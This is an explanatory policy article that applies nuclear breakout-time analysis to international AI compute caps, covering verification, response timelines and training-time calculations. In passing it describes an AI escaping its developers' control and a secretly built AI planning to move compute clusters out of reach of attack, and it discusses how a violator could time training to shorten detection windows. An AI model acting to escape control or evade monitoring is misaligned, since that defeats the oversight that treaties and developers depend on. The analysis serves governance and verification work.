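# Breakout time and covert development under international compute caps

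## Compute caps and the nuclear idea of breakout time

An international compute cap would limit how much computing power ("compute") states and companies may use to develop artificial intelligence. Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Breakout time is the time a party would need, after deciding to violate the cap, to reach the dangerous capability that the cap exists to prevent. The party could break out openly, with chips and data centres that the others already know about, or work in secret with undeclared ones, which arms-control specialists call "sneakout".

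The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control. In the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, American diplomats started from a breakout time they could accept and looked for limits on centrifuges and uranium that would produce it. A few AI researchers have proposed reasoning about AI chips in a similar way. No international compute cap is in force as of December 2026, so nobody has observed an AI breakout. Estimates rest on calculations, models and measured trends in AI, and the nuclear case is the closest precedent.

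### How developers make frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights.

Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. Software feeds the model passages from a very large body of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12, or roughly 10^24 FLOP.

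Post-training is further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning uses selected examples of the behaviour developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the software strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, a programmer or an agent that carries out long tasks, and it has usually taken much less compute than pre-training.

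Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Developers can also improve results at this stage by letting a model reason at length or by running many copies together. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector who finds a hall full of them still has to work out what they are being used for.

Chips are the easiest input to count. Code and data are easy to copy, and know-how is in people's heads, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 AI chips, billions of dollars of hardware and the power consumption of a medium-sized city. Inspectors could visit such sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges this approach feasible immediately if governments grant access. Ordinary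 computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips in scattered locations.

Analysts often express chip capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. Real training runs achieve only part of that peak. At 40%, one H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 100,000 of them would need about seven hours. A compute cap can limit the FLOP in a single training run, the number of chips a party may hold, or the number it may connect. Enforcing a limit on FLOP requires knowing what the chips are computing, whereas enforcing a limit on holdings mainly requires a reliable count.

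### Two proposed agreements

The stricter of two detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not train above 10^24. The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about four times the general limit. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have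 to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips running at 40% of peak would take about five years to reach the general limit and six months to reach the post-training limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, but people could keep using existing models.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more permissive scheme called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan's authors think the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries keep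 adding compute and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors put the chance of this or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Kokotajlo's interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The proposals affect breakout differently. MIRI's draft tries to hold capabilities constant, whereas Plan A lets them rise along with the stock of chips. In the interview, Kokotajlo acknowledges that if the deal collapsed after some years, the parties would resume racing with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. Plan A therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal fails.

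### The uranium calculation

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a standard weapon needs uranium enriched to about 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the uranium-235 share in stages. Breakout calculations conventionally end at one "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, says could be enough to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment.

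Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Breakout time is the work required divided by the rate at which the centrifuges perform it:

T = (M × w) / (N × s)

Here M is the mass of weapons-grade uranium in kilograms, w is the enrichment work needed per kilogram, N is the number of centrifuges, and s is the yearly output of each centrifuge. The value of w depends heavily on the starting stock. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, puts it at 170 SWU per kilogram from natural uranium, 63 from uranium enriched to 3.67%, and under 18 from uranium enriched to 19.75%. A country that holds 3.67% uranium, a grade suited to power reactors, has already done more than 60% of the work, and one that holds 19.75% uranium has done about 90%.

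Before the deal, Iran was operating about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* put their average output at 0.79 separative work units (SWU) each a year, or about 7,100 SWU in total. Making 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium from low-enriched stock takes about 1,760 SWU, which those centrifuges would supply in three months. The White House's official estimate was two to three months.

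The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), changed two terms of the formula by limiting Iran to 5,060 centrifuges for enriching uranium and cutting its low-enriched stockpile from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg of uranium gas. The remaining stockpile would yield only about a quarter of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. That raises the total work to about 3,940 SWU, and 5,060 centrifuges deliver about 4,000 SWU a year. The figures below apply the same formula to each combination.

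| Starting stock | 9,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Ample uranium at 3.67% | 3.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 6.7 months | 11.8 months |
| Natural uranium only | 8.0 months | 14.2 months |

Neither limit would have produced a one-year breakout time by itself. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators were instructed to reach one year and hold it for a decade or more, and that they could trade the limits against each other, for instance by accepting a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges. One year was a target for designing the agreement, which does not explicitly mandate a breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). Iran accepted limits on its number of centrifuges, the size of its uranium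 stockpile and its enrichment level, all of which inspectors could check.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. For the same 9,000 machines and low-enriched feed, the Wisconsin Project calculated 1.6 months, because it assumed 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb and a less thorough extraction, which requires less enrichment work but more feed. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gave three months in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, using a higher output per machine and more uranium per bomb. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly two, even though inspectors had counted the machines.

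The JCPOA's limits also could not undo what Iran had learned. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its programme. By May 2025, shortly before strikes on Iran's facilities, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that breakout would probably take less than a week. State Department officials judged that a return to the limits would lengthen breakout time, but no longer to a full year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) links this estimate to what Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges.

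### Fissile material and finished weapons

Critics object that breakout estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb, not the time needed to build one. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran would still have to convert the uranium gas to powder, make a metal core, assemble the other components and fit the device to a missile. Former US officials thought this could take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and two years for a weapon. A government would also have little reason to provoke other countries for one untested device, and building several would take more uranium and time.

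The association also objects that breakout time measures capacity but does not measure intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's estimated breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six months, yet US reporting found no decision to build a weapon. Treating the estimate as a countdown can make military action look more urgent than the evidence warrants.

A cautious government can reasonably raise the alarm over fissile material, as long as nobody mistakes the material for a finished weapon. *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls producing fissile material arguably the hardest and most resource-intensive step, and observes that a state could hide the later steps more easily. Enrichment plants are large and inspectors can measure what happens in them, whereas a workshop that shapes metal may escape notice. Breakout calculations are less useful, however, when a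 state enriches in secret. US intelligence considered it more likely that Iran would use undeclared plants than declared ones, and a count of declared centrifuges does not cover that case. The JCPOA dealt with it separately, through inspections.

### From centrifuges to chips

Researchers in AI governance first raised the breakout question in parts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda published in May 2025, lists some 400 open questions, including how long an actor would need to produce AI chips domestically, build an AI data centre or reach a given level of model capability. Scher and colleagues then used the term "breakout time" itself when they described a possible objection to their own treaty.

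Part of the uranium formula applies to compute caps. Chips resemble centrifuges because they set the rate of work and are not used up by it. Retained models, which are trained models that a party may keep and run under a cap, resemble the enriched stockpile because developers have already put most of the work into them. The comparison becomes less reliable when one tries to put numbers into the formula.

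AI chips are already plentiful. Companies in the United States and China own the chips on which they trained their frontier models, and both proposals let most of those chips keep running. Iran, by contrast, had never built a weapon, and the JCPOA limited it to a few thousand weak centrifuges. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping most AI chips running may leave too little time to stop a violator. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. They keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty.

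The amount of training compute needed to produce a dangerous model is also unknown, and it is falling. AI has no constant like the nuclear figure of 25 kg, which *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) traces, through a quoted passage, to the agency's first safeguards glossary in 1980. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has dropped threefold each year as methods improved. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, after five years at that rate it would take about 4 × 10^23, which is below the MIRI draft's ceiling. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the invention of the transformer architecture, which current language models use, cut requirements about sevenfold. The threefold rate comes from years of open research on rapidly growing computer clusters, so it might slow under a cap. MIRI's proposed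 research restrictions are meant to ensure that it does.

AI also differs from uranium in that it can speed up its own development. Enriched uranium shortens the remaining path to a bomb but does not improve the enrichment process. A sufficiently capable model could write training software, run experiments and find more efficient algorithms, so the remaining work could shrink during the breakout. The uranium formula has no term for this. A limit on training alone may also fail if the parties keep models that are already good at AI research, so the MIRI draft aims to halt development before such models exist.

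Finally, advanced AI may endanger the country that builds it. Kokotajlo argues in the interview with Rodriguez that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on the country that built it, but he thinks advanced AI would more likely than not escape its developers' control under current conditions. A government that shared this view would have a reason to stay inside the cap even if its breakout time were short. A government that expected to keep control would see a short breakout time as an opportunity to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

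## What counts as breakout, and how long others have to respond

A nuclear breakout estimate ends at 25 kg of uranium-235. AI has no agreed equivalent, so an analyst has to choose an endpoint, and that choice can change the estimate from hours to years. Whether a breakout time is dangerously short also depends on how quickly other parties can detect and stop a violation. Six months is plenty if they can do so in one month, but too short if they need a year.

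### Five possible endpoints

The mildest endpoint for measuring breakout time is exceeding the permitted compute. It is easy to define because the treaty sets the limit, and inspectors at a declared site could observe it if they can tell what the chips are computing. It also gives the shortest estimate. With 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak, a party would pass the MIRI draft's general limit in about seven hours. Developers have already trained models beyond that limit, so the breach would endanger nobody by itself and is more useful as a warning than as the endpoint for breakout time.

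A violator that overtakes the best permitted model has something its rivals are not allowed to build. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because a secret model does not appear in public tests. The compute required is uncertain, and with a fixed number of chips, training time grows in proportion to it. The same 100,000 chips would need about a month for 10^26 FLOP and nine and a half months for 10^27. It is also unclear how much being overtaken matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic model of a pause between two AI powers, explicitly assumes that it is decisive. In the same model, however, the overtaken leader still reaches the next major milestone first once it restarts.

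A violator may be able to get serious help with biological or cyber weapons sooner than the severity of that help suggests, because it could train an existing model on one narrow subject without overtaking any rival. Evaluators can test a model for such help if they have access to it, but a government that has trained one in secret will not hand it over. Someone also has to judge how much help counts as serious. If the permitted models already provide that much, breakout time to this endpoint is zero, and a cap on further training cannot lengthen it.

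Automating AI research matters mainly because of what could follow. Gan borrows a scenario from Plan A's forecasters in which a leading developer at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, so the first half of Gan's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These inputs are illustrative, and Gan also runs a version that takes 36 months. In the model, a project with a quarter of the research compute progresses half as fast at a given level of capability. Measuring breakout time to the start of automation, instead of to the point where AI surpasses the scientists, would shorten the estimate by a year and a half in the main scenario. It would also leave others some time to respond before progress is fastest. However, they might not notice when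 automation begins, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether people or models are directing the experiments.

The most serious endpoint is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. It gives the longest and least certain estimate of breakout time, because it depends on what the AI can do in the physical world and how well others can defend themselves. Some of the preparations would probably be visible.

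### Whether a finished model is enough

Uranium enrichment is easier to detect than the later work on a weapon, but AI may reverse this order. A government might train a model inside one closed building but would find it much harder to hide the factories, robots and weapons that the model helped it build. If the violator needs those things, an estimate of breakout time that ends when the model is finished leaves out a period in which others could still act.

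The online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A centred on this question. One critic preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain altogether. The critic granted that an AI able to produce an unstoppable army from a basement would be a catastrophe, but expected a secret project to grow more conventionally, with robots building better robots, more chips and fleets of drones. In a world that had given up advanced computing, the critic argued, other states would notice this buildup and bomb it. The critic considered Plan A riskier because it leaves huge computing clusters and a robot economy in place. On this view, a secretly built AI could plan how to move a few per cent of the clusters out of reach of bombs and then use them with the existing robots and drones.

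The project's side countered that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but could matter a great deal after a dismantling. By 2040 such a project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and be a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence perhaps a few years after that. The project's side added that neither arrangement was obviously safer.

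Neither side had evidence about how much industry an advanced AI would need, and they were discussing different things. The critic was concerned with how much a violator must build, and the reply was about how far ahead of everyone else the violator would be. A long build-out also would not protect others from a cyberattack, which may require only the model and enough chips to run it. Once training ends, the model is easy to copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fit on a single storage drive, so destroying the data centre would no longer destroy the model. A cautious government would therefore plan to act before the model is finished and treat any time the violator needs to build industry as extra time to respond.

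### When the clock starts

Breakout time runs from the decision to violate the cap, which is the natural starting point for the violator but which nobody else can observe. A treaty body might prefer to count from the first prohibited act, which a treaty can define, and an intelligence agency from the first sign it could detect. The invented example below applies all three starting points to one hidden project. In it, a government spends six months on lawful preparation, such as hiring staff and writing training code, before it moves undeclared chips into a building and begins to train.

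| Event | Month | Months left before the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The government decides to violate the cap | 0 | 15 |
| It starts a prohibited training run | 6 | 9 |
| The site's power use becomes detectable | 8 | 7 |
| A rival's analysts notice it | 11 | 4 |
| The project reaches the endpoint | 15 | 0 |

One could truthfully report a breakout time of fifteen, nine or seven months for this project. The rival has four months to respond in every case, but to calculate this correctly it must measure breakout and detection from the same event. If it subtracts the five months between the first prohibited act and detection from the fifteen months between the decision and breakout, it will wrongly conclude that it has ten months. A party could also complete the lawful preparation in advance, perhaps before it has decided anything, and its breakout time from the decision would then fall to nine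 months.

### The parts of response time

After detecting a possible violation, other governments have to confirm it, establish who is responsible, choose a response and carry it out. Gan cites a similar division in a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, the strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

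Confirmation could be quick at declared sites. Plan A relies on equipment that continuously monitors what the chips are doing, though Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Confirmation at an undeclared site requires someone to get inside, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that even simple inspections and chip counts require physical access.

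The Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA), for example, let inspectors request daily access to the relevant buildings at Natanz, Iran's declared enrichment site. The deal's text, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), set a slower procedure for undeclared locations. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification, a stage with no deadline. If it then requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree on arrangements. If they didn't agree, a Joint Commission of the deal's participants had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by the votes of at least five of its eight members. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out. These steps could take up to 24 days from the request for access.

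Critics thought the real delay would be longer. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* counted up to 54 days, because a refusal after day 24 led only to another dispute process of about a month. The centre also objected that inspectors had to show Iran the basis for their suspicion, which might discourage intelligence agencies from sharing evidence, and that inspectors would hesitate to provoke a confrontation over a weak lead. President Obama answered that 24 days would be soon enough because nuclear material leaves a trace. This argument applies less well to AI, because a training run leaves no radioactive residue. 24 days is also enough time to erase records and take away a copy of the model, although thousands of chips and their cooling equipment would be harder to remove. Governments can depend less on access by gathering their own evidence,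 and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally.

Attribution is likely to be harder for AI than for uranium. An enrichment plant stands on one country's territory, and few organisations other than governments could build one. A company might break a compute cap without its government's knowledge, or do so on chips it rents abroad. Other governments would then have to judge whether they faced a national breakout or a crime that the host government would help them stop.

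The JCPOA's negotiators tried to speed up the decision by changing what would happen if nobody agreed. A complaint went to the Joint Commission for 15 days, then to foreign ministers, an advisory board or both for another 15, and back to the Commission for 5. The complaining state could then notify the Security Council. Earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. This "snapback" took 65 days, or 30 if the complaining state skipped the first 35 days, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), an advocacy group in Washington, describes as optional.

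In practice the governments took far longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran stopped the IAEA's JCPOA-specific monitoring in February 2021, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked snapback in August 2025. Political choices, not the procedure, caused the gap of four and a half years. Deadlines of this kind limit delay only after a government has decided to start the procedure.

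### The timeliness condition

Monitoring can prevent a successful breakout only if

detection delay + response time < breakout time

with detection delay and breakout time counted from the same event. Put differently, detection has to come within the response window, which is breakout time less response time. Gan's version adds that a scheduled end to the pause also limits the danger, because the other side will then restart whether or not it has noticed anything.

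On paper, the JCPOA's target of a one-year breakout time met the condition at declared sites. Suppose Iran had begun making weapons-grade uranium at Natanz and inspectors had needed a week to notice. The full dispute and snapback procedure would have ended on day 72, leaving more than nine months for the sanctions to have an effect or for governments to choose something stronger. Before the deal, the White House estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, so the same 72 days would have used up most or all of it.

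Gan gives a case in which an agreement meets the condition at first and later fails it. A follower that secretly resumes development at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. One that resumes after a year of compliance needs only 8.6 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. If detection takes ten months, the leader has two months to respond in the first case, but in the second the follower catches up before it is detected.

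The condition also depends on what counts as an effective response. In the invented example above, the rival has four months. If it followed the JCPOA's procedures for access and then for snapback, it would need 89 days, plus time for the clarification stage. Sanctions would return about a month before the project finished. That is formally in time, but the sanctions would be unlikely to stop the project.

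### How quickly each response could work

A government can restart its own AI programme without anyone's permission. In the main example, Gan assumes that this takes no time, which is plausible only for a country that has kept its chips, staff and data centres ready. A country that has to build a data centre would take longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site and about four months for the fastest large AI data centre completed so far. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to leave an agreement at four months' notice, so they could stay ahead of an outsider that had just started building. Restarting protects a government's relative position, but it leaves the violator's project running and revives the race that the cap was meant to prevent.

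Sanctions can return within one or two months under a procedure like snapback, but no similar timetable exists for when they change a government's behaviour. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for a violation and that damage to their reputation would be the main deterrent.

Chips could be cut off by embargoing new ones or by switching off those already installed. An embargo is feasible because a handful of companies make the essential components, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. But it would do little against a breakout lasting a year, because the violator could keep using the chips it already had. The critic in the Plan A discussion guessed that most of these would last about five years. Switching off installed chips would be much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole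 monitored facility from a single point, but in a national breakout the operator may answer to the violator. Finke describes a stronger arrangement in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt it by withholding a key, though Finke's analysis assumes that they will not have this power. Neither method would reach a hidden site.

The speed of sabotage is unknown. Barnett and Scher argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain rivals only while states can see into each other's projects and have the means to disrupt them. Their open research questions include which methods are available, how effective they are and how much they risk escalation.

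A government could destroy a known data centre soon after ordering an attack, so most of the delay would come from finding the site and deciding to attack it. An attack can also make the next violation harder to detect. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) reports that, months after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran had agreed in principle to renewed inspections, but there was no date for the inspectors' return because the Iranian government no longer trusted the IAEA.

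## Open breakout: training a frontier model from declared chips

An open breakout uses declared chips, so other parties can estimate how long it would take to train a dangerous model, much as nuclear analysts used Iran's declared centrifuges to estimate its breakout time. The estimate starts with the length of a single training run, but gathering the chips, preparing the run and finishing the model can take longer than the run.

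### The training-time formula

Engineers call the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice its utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the length of a training run is

days = F / (N × p × u × 86,400)

Here F is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

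| Training compute | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

For 16 chips and MIRI's general limit of 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives about 1,800 days, or five years. MIRI gives 730 days in its explanation of the thresholds, which implies that each chip does about 10^15 FLOP per second of useful work. That is nearly all of an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, but only about half its peak with 8-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers is possible, so a monitoring body should not count on having five years.

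A hurried project might also achieve less than 40% utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates, 100,000 chips would take 33 to 77 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that keeping utilisation high takes a lot of work as chips get faster and engineers divide training among more of them. A team that had not trained a large model for years would probably need time to recover that skill.

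The figures for a million chips are lower bounds. Training proceeds in steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Extra chips let a developer process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount, adding text barely increases how much each step improves the model. Doubling the number of chips then no longer halves the training time.

### How much compute a violator would need

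The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

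Other parties might need more compute, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP also covers only most of its 2026 Claude models, so the largest may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a larger successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. On 100,000 chips, those runs would last about three and fourteen months, respectively.

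We cannot infer from existing models how much compute a dangerous one would take. MIRI describes its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this amount is too little for superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could perform that many operations in three days, and no limit on chips could prevent it. The calculations below use 10^26 FLOP because developers have shown that it is enough to train a frontier model. That makes it a reasonable reference point when the endpoint is overtaking the best permitted model.

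### Algorithmic progress

Scher and colleagues cite an older estimate that required compute falls threefold each year, which measures progress in pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It uses a statistical model that puts the results of many tests on one scale, so that AI models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. The table applies both rates to a model that initially takes 10^26 FLOP to train, using 10,000 chips.

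| Years of progress | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 48 days |
| 2 | 32 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 1.3 days |

At the sixfold rate, the required compute would drop below MIRI's ceiling after about two and a half years, compared with just over four years at the threefold rate. If a cap does not slow research, its limits would therefore have to fall every year to preserve breakout time.

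The current rate may be higher than either figure. According to Radar Digital, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Estimates also depend on which models they compare. If a developer uses a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods, others can soon match its model with much less compute, which makes progress look faster than it is among the most efficient developers.

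How much a cap would reduce these rates is uncertain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and calculates that even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. This measure is preliminary and doesn't weigh how much each innovation contributed, but it suggests that holding breakout time steady would require restrictions on research as well as chips.

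Plan A instead requires developers to share their advances publicly. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this arrangement, because sharing is safe only while every cluster large enough to exploit the advances is monitored. Nesov replies that whether it does depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut compute requirements by about a factor of three, in which case a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Either way, a party to Plan A that broke out openly would start with the best published methods.

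Progress also affects when a violator would choose to begin. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, waiting one day shortens a run of length t by about g × t days, so waiting saves time whenever the run would last longer than 1/g. Sixfold annual progress corresponds to a g of 1.79 per year, which makes 1/g about 204 days. A violator with 10,000 chips would need 290 days if it started at once, but it could wait 71 days, train for 204, and finish about two weeks earlier. The greater advantage is that other parties would have 204 days instead of 290 to detect the prohibited run while it was under way.

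*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to commercial developers. Chips and methods are improving and budgets are growing, which together make training runs longer than about four and a half months uneconomic. The research group Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months. A cap that slowed these trends would make longer runs worthwhile, including runs on small numbers of chips.

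### Bringing the chips together

The formula treats the chips as one machine, but they are usually spread among many owners and sites. According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total between them at the end of 2025. A government could requisition the rest of the chips on its territory. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that pooling American chips in one national project would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five.

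Many of those chips would be running existing models for users, because inference would be the main use permitted under a cap on training. An open breakout would therefore largely consist of converting inference chips to training. Leading developers currently use much of their compute for research instead. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

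The difficulty of conversion depends on the network. In inference, each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips, often a single server or rack, and the copies do not need to communicate with each other. In training, many such groups process different text at the same time, then combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next step. They repeat this every few seconds for weeks.

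Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each correction takes two bytes, and each step involves ten seconds of computing. Two halls training the model together would have to exchange two terabytes per step. A connection carrying 10 terabits per second would transfer this in 1.6 seconds, so the chips would spend about 86% of their time computing. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 160 seconds, the chips would compute only 6% of the time, and a 29-day run would take about 16 months.

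A site originally built for training already has the fast network it needs. Staff would have to stop the inference service, install the training software and test the machines, which might take days. A site built only for inference may need new switches and optical cables, and perhaps a different rack layout, which could take months. These are rough judgements, since nobody has converted a site after a period under a cap. Rewiring a finished building should take less time than constructing one, provided that the equipment is in stock. The fastest construction projects, such as xAI's Colossus cluster, have taken about four months, but Berg and Ho note that even 16 months usually counts as very impressive. An agreement could slow conversion by controlling how sites are built.

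Developers can train over a slow network by having each site work alone for longer and exchange updates less often, though this makes training less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that scattered chips could train models at close to frontier scale. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at problems.

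Electricity is a smaller obstacle if the chips stay at their current sites, which already have power. Moving them to a single site would require a new supply. Berg and Ho's figures for H100 servers imply that 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, including overheads such as cooling, and that a million need about 1.4 gigawatts, or a quarter of New York City's average consumption. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho expect that a determined government could redirect capacity already planned or operating nearby.

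### Preparing and finishing the model

A violator also needs training data. A run of 10^26 FLOP could train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. A company that trained frontier models before the cap would probably still have a suitable dataset, unless the agreement required the company to delete it. A newcomer would have to collect and filter one.

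Post-training takes a larger share of the time than of the FLOP. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, 100,000 chips would spend 26 days on pre-training and 12 on reinforcement learning, or 38 days in total instead of 29. Skipping reinforcement learning would lose much of the benefit of training the model. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3.

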